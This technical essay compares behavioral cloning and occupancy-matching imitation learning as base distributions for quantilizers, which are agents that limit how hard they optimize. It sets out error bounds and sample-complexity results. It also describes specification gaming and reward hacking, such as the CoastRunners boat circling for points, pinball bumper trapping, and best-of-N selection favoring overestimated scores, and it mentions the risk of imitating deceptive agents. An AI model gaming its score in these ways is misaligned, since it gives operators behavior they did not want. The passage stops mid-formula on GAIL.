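# Imitating People by Matching the States They Visit or by Copying Their Actions: Which Gives a Better Base Distribution for a Quantilizer?

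## Quantilizers, imitation and what a base distribution must supply

A quantilizer is an AI agent designed to limit how hard it optimizes. A conventional optimizing agent scores every option and takes the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer also scores its options, but it picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, which gives each option the probability it would have in ordinary behavior. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of the distribution. With q = 1, it behaves ordinarily, and as q shrinks toward zero, its choice approaches the best option in the distribution.

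Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. She worried that the score an agent maximizes doesn't capture everything its operators care about. The abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its score doesn't penalize crashes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several milder cases that have already happened, including an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling one spot to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

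### The 1/q guarantee

Let B(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer sorts the options from highest score to lowest and goes down the list until the options it has passed hold a total probability of q. It discards the rest. The survivors' probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make the total 1. A survivor ends up with Q(a) = B(a)/q and a discarded option with Q(a) = 0. One option may straddle the cutoff, and it receives whatever probability remains, which is never more than its own B(a)/q. So for every option:

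Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that option a does. Multiplying the bound on each option's probability by c(a) and summing over all options shows that the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base. Quantilizers are attractive because this bound holds even if nobody knows c.

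Suppose a person facing some task might choose any of 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which is harmful. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 1,000 plans with the best scores and picks one at random. If the harmful plan scores badly, it is excluded. In the worst case it scores well, perhaps because it does damage that the score doesn't count, and the quantilizer picks it with probability 1 in 1,000. A maximizer would always pick the harmful plan if it scored highest. The protection weakens as q shrinks. At q = 0.01 the worst case is 1 in 100, and at q = 0.0001 the quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring plan, which makes it a maximizer.

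Taylor also proved that no method gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer under such a limit. Suppose the operators require expected harm to be at most 1/q times its level under B, whatever the harm turns out to be. Then no option a can have a probability above B(a)/q, because all the harm might come from that one option. Expected score is then highest when the best option gets its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which gives the quantilizer.

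Carey restates the guarantee in terms of what the designer wants. He splits this into the explicit score and an unstated remainder, and calls human demonstrations "k-adequate" if the remainder, averaged over human behavior, is at least −k. If the remainder is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. For example, if people lose one point on average to things the score omits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most ten on average.

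The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the condition that the remainder only subtracts. If half the ordinary options in a base do great unstated good and half do great unstated damage, the average is about zero, but a quantilizer that sorts by the score might keep only the damaging half. Carey shows that with no upper limit on the unstated good, quantilization has no performance guarantee, while plain imitation of the demonstrations keeps one. MIRI's summary of the limits Taylor found includes the same weakness, that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

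### What makes a base usable

The base distribution has to make harmful options rare, since the quantilizer may multiply their probability by 1/q, and useful options fairly common, since otherwise q must be tiny. If one plan in a million solves the task, q has to be around one in a million too, and the guarantee then permits a million-fold rise in harm. In a survey of open problems in AI safety, Taylor and colleagues (2016) say the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to define a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task and from which a random draw is still safe.

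The base must also give zero probability to actions that people ordinarily never take. A quantilizer then never takes those actions, whatever the value of q. Carey proves that any strategy that puts some probability on an action absent from the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly, because the demonstrations give no information about how bad that action is. A weighted sum of the imitation and optimization objectives, the more common way to combine them, doesn't rule out such actions.

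Sampling from the base must also take little compute. An agent can quantilize approximately by drawing N options from the base and taking the one with the best score. An option can win only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises at most N-fold, which is the same limit with N in place of 1/q. Drawing a thousand options gives about ten bits of selection but takes a thousand times the compute of drawing one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about using a model of human text as the base, argues that training a bigger model for longer is a better use of compute. A reply to the post accepted much of this but said quantilizers should instead be compared with agents that do not sample from human behavior at all, adding that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than those agents when the base is safe and mild filtering is enough.

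Recent work on robots gives a reason to keep the filtering mild. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies this kind of selection in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As N grew, selection increasingly favored candidates whose predicted scores were too high. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well without the behavior the score is meant to measure. The paper also tests a softer rule, at N = 75, that spreads the choice over several high scorers so that no single overestimate decides it. A quantilizer's random pick within the top fraction gives similar protection.

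### Why human behavior, and why someone must learn it

The usual proposal is to use human behavior as the base distribution. MIRI's summary gives the example of a set of actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them", which makes the agent a compromise between a human and a maximizer. People attempt all kinds of tasks every day and rarely cause catastrophes. Such a base gives very low probability to strategies that people would find bizarre, such as lowering the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, or seizing resources as a step toward an unrelated goal. It also gives very low probability to building a maximizer and handing it the job, which is otherwise an obvious loophole for an agent that only aims to do well enough.

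"The distribution of human behavior" needs a careful definition. A perfect predictor of one person at one moment would put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose among. The spread must come from differences between people in the same situation, differences in one person from day to day, or the model's uncertainty about which person and which day it is predicting. This last kind of spread is a property of the model, but a quantilizer will still select from it.

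Nobody can write this distribution down, because the probability that a person turns the wheel a little or types a given sentence depends on too many circumstances for any list of rules to cover. We have only a finite sample of recordings, and an agent will meet situations that none of them contains. So someone has to fit a model to the recordings and use it as the base. In a discussion under an article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant liked Taylor's idea but said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

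Carey tried the simplest method on three video-game-like tasks. He ranked recorded human episodes by the explicit score, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to copy the actions in those episodes. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, he played 901 episodes himself, and the score rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, he and a volunteer supplied 3,835 episodes, and the score rewarded leaning forward. For Video Pinball, he took 380 episodes from an existing collection of human play. The true objective there penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely.

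Agents that maximized the explicit score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true objective. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the distribution it should copy.

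### States, actions and trajectories

A bicycle ride to work along a canal can illustrate the basic terms of imitation learning. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as where the bicycle is on the path, how fast it is going and who is ahead. The action is what the rider does then, such as steering left or braking. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over the whole ride, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. A twenty-minute ride with one decision a second has a horizon of 1,200.

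Occupancy is the average fraction of a ride that the rider spends in a given state taking a given action. If a 1,200-second ride includes, on average, 60 seconds of standing at a crossing with the brake on, that pair of state and action has an occupancy of 0.05. If each pair has a reward that adds up over the steps of a ride, the expected total is T times the sum over all pairs of occupancy multiplied by reward. An imitator with the same occupancy as the demonstrator for every pair therefore has the same expected total under any such reward, so the imitation gap, the demonstrator's expected total minus the imitator's, is zero.

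A policy can match occupancy without matching trajectories. Suppose half the commuters keep to the left of the path all the way and half keep to the right, and the state records only how far along the path the rider is. A rider who tosses a coin every second to choose a side has the same occupancy as the commuters, but swerves between sides as none of them do. Copying actions from the same state produces the same swerving. The fix is to include more information in the state or let the policy depend on the history of the ride.

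The distinction matters for quantilizers because they can rank either single actions or whole trajectories. If an agent quantilizes each action separately, the probability of a given trajectory can rise 1/q-fold at every step, and so (1/q)^T-fold over T steps. With q = 1/8 and two steps, the limit is 64-fold, compared with 8-fold for an agent that ranks whole two-step sequences. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If decisions are independent and their harms add up, however, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes that assumption to problems in which actions change the state, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy. But harm does not always add up this way. A destructive program, for example, is typed entirely with ordinary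 keystrokes. A base distribution that is human-like one action at a time can still be a poor guide to which sequences people produce.

### Copying actions or matching visited states

Behavioral cloning trains a model to give high probability to the actions people took in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no simulator and no interaction with the world beyond the recorded data. If the model perfectly predicted the probabilities of a person's next action from the full history of the ride, it would reproduce the human distribution over trajectories exactly.

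Real models predict imperfectly, and small mistakes lead to larger ones. The cloned cyclist drifts a few centimeters toward the water. The commuters rarely rode there, so the recordings hold few examples of what to do next, and the model guesses worse than usual. That guess takes the bicycle closer to the edge, where there are no examples at all. Researchers call this compounding error, and it can happen even if the model was nearly perfect on every recorded state. In bad cases, the total error grows faster than the length of the task.

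Occupancy matching trains the policy on its own rides. The policy acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and training adjusts it so that the states it visits and the actions it takes there become more like those in the recordings. Training corrects a policy that wanders to the water's edge, because commuters are seldom there. One form, moment matching, trains the policy to match the human riders' averages of chosen quantities, such as speed or distance from the edge. Another, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the human rides and trains a policy to earn it. A third, adversarial imitation, gets its reward from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell human behavior from the imitator's. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that cloning typically measures only the error in predicting actions, while methods that learn a reward also take into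 account the environment and the distribution of trajectories.

### Three senses of "optimizing"

Quantilizers are meant to limit optimization, so building one on a base distribution produced by optimization may be a mistake. That depends on what "optimizing" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

Occupancy matching searches during training by trying out behavior and reinforcing whatever earns more of the learned reward. Cloning only minimizes its error in predicting recorded actions, so it doesn't favor an action because of where it leads. A search over consequences can find behavior that satisfies the learned reward but that no person would produce, which is the failure a quantilizer is meant to prevent.

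It can also mean that the finished policy pursues a goal, choosing actions because they further that goal, even in situations unlike its training. Using search during training doesn't guarantee such a policy, and training without search can still produce one, because a model that copies many kinds of agents may copy some with bad aims. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about models of human text, where asking for the actions of very capable agents raises the chance of drawing an action from a misaligned or deceptive one.

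It can also mean that the people in the recordings pursue goals, as the cyclist does in trying to get to work. Any faithful copy of them will look purposeful, and a quantilizer's base distribution should too, because aimless behavior would contain few useful plans. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the stronger assumption that people approximately maximize a reward. Taylor and colleagues call that assumption faulty, since people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral", and for this reason they doubt that the method will scale safely. A policy that maximizes the inferred reward may then be more single-minded than the people it imitates.

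Cloning and occupancy matching both try to copy people who have goals. Cloning does this without searching over consequences, but it can drift into states where it no longer acts like a person. Occupancy matching uses such a search to correct the drift. The open questions are which method produces whole trajectories closer to people's, including the rare harmful ones, and whether the search leaves behind a policy that exploits its learned reward or pursues a goal of its own. These questions matter for the quantilizer's guarantee because the factor 1/q multiplies any harm in the learned base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also argues that an optimizer working near a learned imitator can exploit odd possibilities that the imitator has not ruled out.

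## The cliff problem: how imitation error grows with the length of a task

The usual measure of performance lost to drift is the imitation gap, which in the worst case grows with the square of the horizon for behavioral cloning but only in proportion to the horizon for occupancy matching. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves both rates within one framework and uses a toy problem named CLIFF to show that imitators can lose that much. The two rates use different measures of error, though people often cite the contrast in favor of occupancy matching.

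The gap matters for a quantilizer because the reward that defines the gap can be any function of state and action, including the negative of a harm that nobody has specified. With that choice of reward, the gap is the extra harm that the learned base does compared with people, provided that the total harm is the sum of the harm at each step. A quantilizer that ranks whole trajectories can multiply that extra harm by up to 1/q.

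### Two games on the edge of a cliff

In CLIFF, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff for T steps. At each step, action a₁ moves it one place further along the edge, and action a₂ sends it over the edge. It can never climb back. The agent loses one point for taking a₂ and one for every later step at the bottom. The demonstrator always takes a₁ and loses nothing, while an imitator that takes a₂ at the first step loses T points.

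Swamy and colleagues describe imitation as a game in which the imitator chooses a policy π and a discriminator chooses the function f of state and action that best separates the imitator from the demonstrator. The imitator's error, ε, is the largest separation any allowed f achieves.

In the reward-moment game, which corresponds to occupancy matching, the separation is

U₁(π, f) = (1/T) · ( E_π[ Σ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_D[ Σ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

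E_π averages over the imitator's trajectories, E_D averages over the demonstrator's, and each sum runs over the T steps. The functions f are candidate rewards, scaled to lie between −½ and ½. Computing U₁ requires running the imitator in the environment or a simulator. GAIL, the standard adversarial imitation algorithm, uses a version of this game.

The action-value game uses only the demonstrator's states:

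U₂(π, f) = (1/T) · E_D[ Σ ( f(sₜ, π) − f(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here f(sₜ, π) is the average of f over the actions the imitator would take in the recorded state sₜ. Behavioral cloning solves a version of this game.

The linear bound has a one-line proof. The true reward r is unknown, but −r/2 is one of the allowed functions, and the imitation gap equals 2T · U₁(π, −r/2). If no allowed function achieves a separation above ε, the gap is at most 2εT.

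For cloning, the proof considers a run in which the demonstrator acts for the first few steps and the imitator takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step earlier changes a single decision, in a state that the demonstrator reached. The resulting change in expected total reward is a difference between two action values, where an action value is the expected reward from a choice onward if the imitator makes all later choices. It takes T of these changes to go from a run that is entirely the demonstrator's to one that is entirely the imitator's, and they add up to the imitation gap. But a single action value can be as large as T, because one choice can affect every later step. Scaling these values down to the range of f takes a factor of 2T, so the gap over all T steps can reach 2εT².

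Both rates can occur in CLIFF. Suppose T = 100 and ε = 0.001. An occupancy matcher with that error can take a₂ at the first step with probability 0.001, which would lose it 0.1 points on average out of a possible 100. A cloned policy with the same ε can take a₂ at the first step with probability 0.1, because its error is averaged over all 100 steps and its other 99 decisions are perfect. It falls in one walk out of ten and loses 10 points on average.

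People never fall in this problem, so a quantilizer with a perfect human base would never fall either. With q = 0.1 and the occupancy-matched base, its chance of falling is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. With the cloned base, the limit is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which gives no protection.

### The same ε measures different things

This comparison holds ε fixed at 0.001 in both games, but that is a much stricter requirement in the reward-moment game than in the action-value game. A policy that steps off the cliff at the start with probability p and otherwise behaves perfectly has an error of p in the reward-moment game, because with probability p it spends the whole walk doing something the demonstrator never does. Its error in the action-value game is p/T, because it differs from the demonstrator in only one of the T states the demonstrator visits. It loses pT points on average, which matches both the linear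 rate (p × T) and the quadratic rate (p/T × T²).

With p = 0.1, this policy has an error of 0.1 in the reward-moment game and 0.001 in the action-value game. An occupancy matcher with an error of 0.001 has therefore met a standard a hundred times stricter than a cloned policy with the same error, so the linear bound doesn't show that occupancy matching produces a better policy from the same data or compute. A cloned policy with an error of 0.00001 has the same worst case on CLIFF as an occupancy matcher with an error of 0.001. Which of the two is easier to get depends on the number of demonstrations and the difficulty of the search, and the bounds don't account for either.

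A developer who tests a cloned policy by how often it predicts held-out human actions could measure 99.9% agreement and still have a policy that falls in one walk out of ten. Running the policy and counting falls would reveal the problem. The average loss also depends on when the errors happen. A policy that takes a₂ with probability 0.001 at every step has the same average agreement and falls in 9.5% of walks, but it loses only about 4.9 points on average, because later falls leave fewer steps to lose.

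Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, found the same two rates for tasks with no fixed end, in which each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Their bound for cloning grows with the square of this horizon, and their bound for GAIL grows linearly with it. They too measure cloning's error by comparing actions in the demonstrator's states and GAIL's by comparing occupancies, and they caution that the result does not make GAIL better overall.

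### Mistakes that an imitator can undo

Swamy and colleagues contrast CLIFF with LOOP, a problem in which the goal is to spend time in one state, s₁. A wrong action can take the imitator to another state, s₂, which the demonstrations never include. The right action in s₂ leads straight back to s₁, but a cloned policy has no data for s₂ and may choose wrongly for the rest of the run, so it can lose nearly as much as on CLIFF. An occupancy matcher visits s₂ during training, receives a low reward for staying there, and learns to leave.

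The two problems differ in recoverability, μ, which is the most that any single action, in any state, can change the total reward if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to repair the worst possible mistake. μ is about 1 in LOOP and about T in CLIFF, because even the demonstrator can't climb out.

Recoverability determines how much an imitator gains from querying the demonstrator during training. An algorithm such as DAgger runs the imitator, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in the states it reached, and trains on the answers. Swamy and colleagues show that the gap for such methods is of order εμT. On LOOP the gap grows linearly with the horizon, but on CLIFF the bound is quadratic again, because the demonstrator's advice can't help an imitator that has already fallen.

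Occupancy matching has the same difficulty when an imitator can make an irreversible mistake at any step. Lemma 7 in the same paper concerns a problem with two states. The right action keeps the agent in the good state, and the wrong one moves it permanently to the bad state, where it loses one point a step. If a policy takes the wrong action with probability κ whenever it is in the good state, its expected loss is the sum of κ(1 − κ)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t) over all steps t, or about κT²/2 when κT is small. With κ = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 4.8 points, whatever method produced the policy. To lose only 0.1 points, the policy must err about once in 50,000 steps, and longer tasks require an even lower error rate. An occupancy matcher still satisfies its linear bound here, but only because reaching a small ε requires such a low error rate.

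In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) states that interaction with the environment is enough for good performance when the problem allows recovery from mistakes, which excludes walking along the edge of a cliff.

Occupancy matching should help a quantilizer a great deal with gradual drift, such as that of the cloned cyclist who edges toward the water but could still steer away. It helps less with a single action that has permanent consequences. Many of the harms that motivate quantilizers are permanent, and to avoid them the base distribution needs an extremely low error rate at each step.

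### The price of the linear bound

Occupancy matching can also require an enormous search to find a policy that passes its stricter test. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a problem named TREE. At each step the agent chooses among |A| actions, each leading to a new state, and the demonstrator always takes the rightmost branch. An early wrong turn changes every state that follows, so an occupancy matcher has to compare whole paths, about |A|ᵀ of them. A cloned policy starts from the demonstrator's position at each level and picks one of |A| branches, so there are only about |A| × T options in all. With two actions and 20 steps, that is roughly a million paths against 40 options. With 100 steps, it is about 10³⁰ against 200.

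Practical algorithms search by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, rather than listing every path. They usually repeat the search each time the learned reward changes. According to Swamy's thesis, the amount of searching required had mostly confined inverse reinforcement learning to fairly short tasks with fast, accurate simulators. Newer methods shorten the search, for instance by starting runs from states in the demonstrations.

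### How many demonstrations each method needs

The bounds so far take ε as given. In practice, error comes largely from having too few demonstrations, and CLIFF is a poor test of that. The demonstrator visits the same states on every walk, so one recording shows the right action in all of them, and a cloned policy that memorizes it never falls. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues made the same objection in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) to an older example used to show quadratic growth, which cloning solves perfectly after a single demonstration.

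In the worst case, any method that learns a T-step task with |S| states from N demonstrations, without knowing the environment, must lose on the order of |S|T²/N. The chance of meeting an unseen state is about |S|/N at each of the T steps, and a bad guess there can ruin up to T steps. The limit holds even if the imitator can act in the environment for N runs and ask the demonstrator for advice along the way. Cloning already achieves this limit when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, so DAgger can't improve on cloning in the worst case.

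Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the demonstrator wherever the recordings show what to do and matches the distribution of visited states elsewhere. Its loss is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N, a factor of √T lower than cloning's. So the T² barrier comes from not knowing how the environment responds, and an accurate simulator provides that knowledge.

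*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) compares three approaches. Ignoring constants and the number of states, the worst-case gap is T²/N for cloning, T/√N for moment matching, and the smaller of T^1.5/N and T/√N for replay estimation, which combines the other two. For T = 100, these formulas give the following gaps, out of a possible 100 points.

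| Demonstrations (N) | Cloning | Moment matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The error bounds for cloning and moment matching are equal when T²/N = T/√N, which gives N = T². For a 100-step task, that is 10,000 demonstrations, or 10,000 per state if the bounds include the number of states. Moment matching has the better guarantee with fewer demonstrations, and cloning does with more.

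Matching visited states becomes the worse method as data accumulates because visit frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true ones, and moment matching reproduces the error. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the agent stays there for the rest of the run, and only the first state gives a reward, of one point per step. By chance, 100 recordings might show the first state 45 times and the second 55 times. A cloned policy learns the demonstrator's action from a single visit to each starting state and loses nothing. A moment matcher can fit the 45–55 split better by sometimes taking an action that the demonstrator never took, which loses about five points in a 100-step task. These chance imbalances typically shrink as 1/√N, so moment matching improves at that slower rate.

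For a quantilizer this failure is worse than a loss of five points, because a slightly uneven sample is enough to make the base give positive probability to an action that people never take.

Cloning fails when there are many states and the recordings miss some of them. In a missing state, the cloned policy has no example to copy and may take an action with permanent consequences. Moment matching chooses the action that leads back to states in the recordings.

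Replay estimation handles both situations. It runs a cloned policy in a simulator and keeps the stretches where the clone is likely to be accurate. This extra data smooths out chance imbalances in the recordings. Where the clone is likely to be inaccurate, replay estimation uses the original data instead. It then matches moments as usual. On a simulated walking robot with 12 demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each, replay estimation came close to the demonstrator's performance while moment matching made little progress. After publication, the researchers fixed bugs and tuned the baseline further. The gap narrowed on the versions with added noise, but replay estimation stayed clearly ahead.

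These rates describe the worst case, which is a different problem for cloning than for moment matching. Error can be much lower on ordinary tasks. In 2021 experiments by Swamy and colleagues, cloning matched the demonstrator on simulated robots once it had enough data, though on one of the robots an occupancy matcher did so with far fewer demonstrations.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning often avoids quadratic growth without a simulator. The clone is trained to minimize the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded actions, which developers also use to pretrain language models. Minimizing this loss fits the probability distribution of whole trajectories. If the demonstrator is deterministic and is one of |Π| candidate policies, the gap is at most of order T·log|Π|/N. This is linear in T when the policy uses the same parameters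 at every step, as most neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, which brings back the T² growth found by Rajaraman and colleagues. Human demonstrators vary, however, and for variable demonstrators the worst case again requires about T² demonstrations, even if the imitator can ask for advice. One lemma, which applies directly to quantilizers, bounds the probability of any event under the clone, such as a fall. This probability is at most twice the event's probability under the demonstrator, plus a term that measures how far apart the two trajectory distributions are and shrinks as log|Π|/N whatever the horizon. All of these results assume that some candidate policy reproduces the demonstrator exactly. If even the best candidate errs on a fraction e of the steps, the loss of ordinary cloning can again reach the order of eT².

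Cloning's improved guarantee makes it less obvious what a simulator adds. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (October 2025), Li, Zhou and Zhang gave a precise answer for demonstrators whose behavior varies. Their algorithm acts in the environment without seeing rewards and learns a model of how the environment responds. In each round, it updates a learned reward by comparing its own runs with the demonstrations, then picks the policy that scores highest on that reward under the most favorable model consistent with the data.

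If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm gets within g of the demonstrator using about σ²·log|R|/g² demonstrations, where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Log-loss cloning needs about σ²·log|Π|/g², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Neither number depends on the horizon. Because the algorithm has a simulator, its demonstrations only have to single out a reward function, while cloning's have to single out a policy. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 10¹⁰⁰ candidate policies, the logarithms are about 7 and 230, so the algorithm would need about 33 times fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues also proved that every method needs on the order of σ²/g² demonstrations, so interaction can't replace human data entirely.

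The saving in demonstrations is less useful for a quantilizer than for a robot with a known kind of task. The guarantee covers only the rewards on the list, and a quantilizer's designer worries about harms that nobody has thought to list. A short list needs few demonstrations but may omit such a harm, and the algorithm's policy could then do more of it than people do without any penalty in training. Lengthening the list to cover more harms uses up the saving.

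### When actions are continuous

The results on log loss assume that a policy can reproduce the demonstrator's action exactly. That is reasonable for words or chess moves, but a steering angle is a real number, so a copy will always be slightly off. By the measure that Foster and colleagues use, a deterministic copy that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree at every step is as bad as one that is wrong by ninety degrees, because neither ever takes exactly the demonstrator's action.

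Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially. On the problems they construct, an imitator acting for T steps has an error at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the smallest error achievable on the demonstrator's own states, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any small push on the system dies out quickly, whether or not the demonstrator is in control.

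The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which environment they came from. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor imitation. A policy that copies the recorded actions well destabilizes one of the environments, where its small errors compound.

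This lower bound applies to every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy with simple noise. These methods include cloning and inverse reinforcement learning that never acts in the environment, so learning a reward does not by itself avoid the bound. An imitator that knew the environment could restrict itself to policies that keep it stable.

Cloning can also avoid exponential error growth by using a more flexible policy. Simchowitz and colleagues tested diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. On their hard example, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. These remedies work only if the environment is stable on its own.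 Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if it may be unstable, like a bicycle that tips over when nobody steers, no method learning only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the worst case.

They also found that errors compound only to a limited extent in plain cloning if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states around the demonstrator's usual path. Anyone collecting data for a base distribution has some control over how varied the demonstrations are. A cyclist who wobbles and corrects herself shows what to do near the water, so recordings that keep the wobbles are probably better for cloning than a set of flawless rides.

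## Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation: how visited states are matched

Occupancy matching usually trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for resembling the demonstrator. Three papers from 2004, 2008 and 2016 developed this approach. Their rewards measure different things, so different kinds of unhuman behavior can still score well under each.

### Matching average features

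Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right weights for these. They assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as being in the middle lane or having just hit another car, with unknown weights w.

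Let μ be the list of a policy's expected totals for each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ, so two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are. An imitator therefore only has to match the demonstrator's μ, which the recordings supply as an average. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run an arbitrary policy and measure its μ.
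2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most under those weights, measure its μ, and return to step 2.

When the loop ends, some mixture of the policies it found has a μ within ε of the demonstrator's. The number of passes and demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng point out that the weights may never equal the demonstrator's real ones, but the guarantee relies only on matching the features.

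The search happens in step 4, which runs a full optimization on every pass. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that separates the human from every policy found so far, and step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier labels as human. Adversarial imitation later used the same setup, with a neural network as the classifier.

The mixture is a problem for a quantilizer because the agent picks one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Suppose commuters on the canal path spend 5% of their time within half a meter of the water, a little on every ride. One policy in the mixture might never go near the water and another might ride along the edge all the way. An agent that uses the second policy on one ride in twenty and the first on the rest matches the commuters' average exactly, yet none of its rides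 looks like theirs. If the danger grows with unbroken time at the edge, the mixture is more dangerous than the commuters, and the guarantee doesn't cover this because no feature measures unbroken time.

### The maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove this ambiguity. Many different mixtures match the same averages, and many reward functions explain the same behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere. They chose the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it adds no preferences of its own. This distribution gives a trajectory ζ the probability

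P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula is exact when actions have certain outcomes, and Ziebart and colleagues give an approximation for other cases.) Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a trajectory exponentially more likely.

Suppose 80% of cyclists pass a bollard on the left and 20% on the right. The formula reproduces those proportions if the reward for passing on the left is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than for passing on the right. An agent that maximized this reward would pass on the left every time. Choosing randomly in the observed proportions keeps the model as varied as the people it imitates, as a quantilizer's base distribution requires.

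Training compares the model's expected features with the recorded ones. If the recorded trips contain more highway miles than the model's trips, the weight on highway miles goes up. Matching the features this way is equivalent to making the recorded trips as probable as possible under the model. To find the model's expected features, the algorithm works backward from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each point. It then works forward from the start to count expected visits. The backward pass searches over consequences, but the resulting policy samples from the continuations instead of taking the best one.

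Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Given the start and destination of 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as an earlier model that chose each turn separately according to the best route available after it. This probability comparison is a more relevant test for a base distribution than a task score, because it measures the distribution itself.

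The maximum-entropy distribution has two weaknesses as a base. If three routes have identical features but cyclists always take the same one, for a reason that no feature records, the model still gives each route a probability of one third. The formula also gives some probability to every trajectory, including those that nobody would take. Ziebart and colleagues limited their model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, mainly to make computation faster. A quantilizer's designer might want the same limit for safety.

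### From inverse reinforcement learning to GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the list of features and allowed the reward r to be any function of state and action. Inverse reinforcement learning then chooses the r that maximizes

E_dem[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r)

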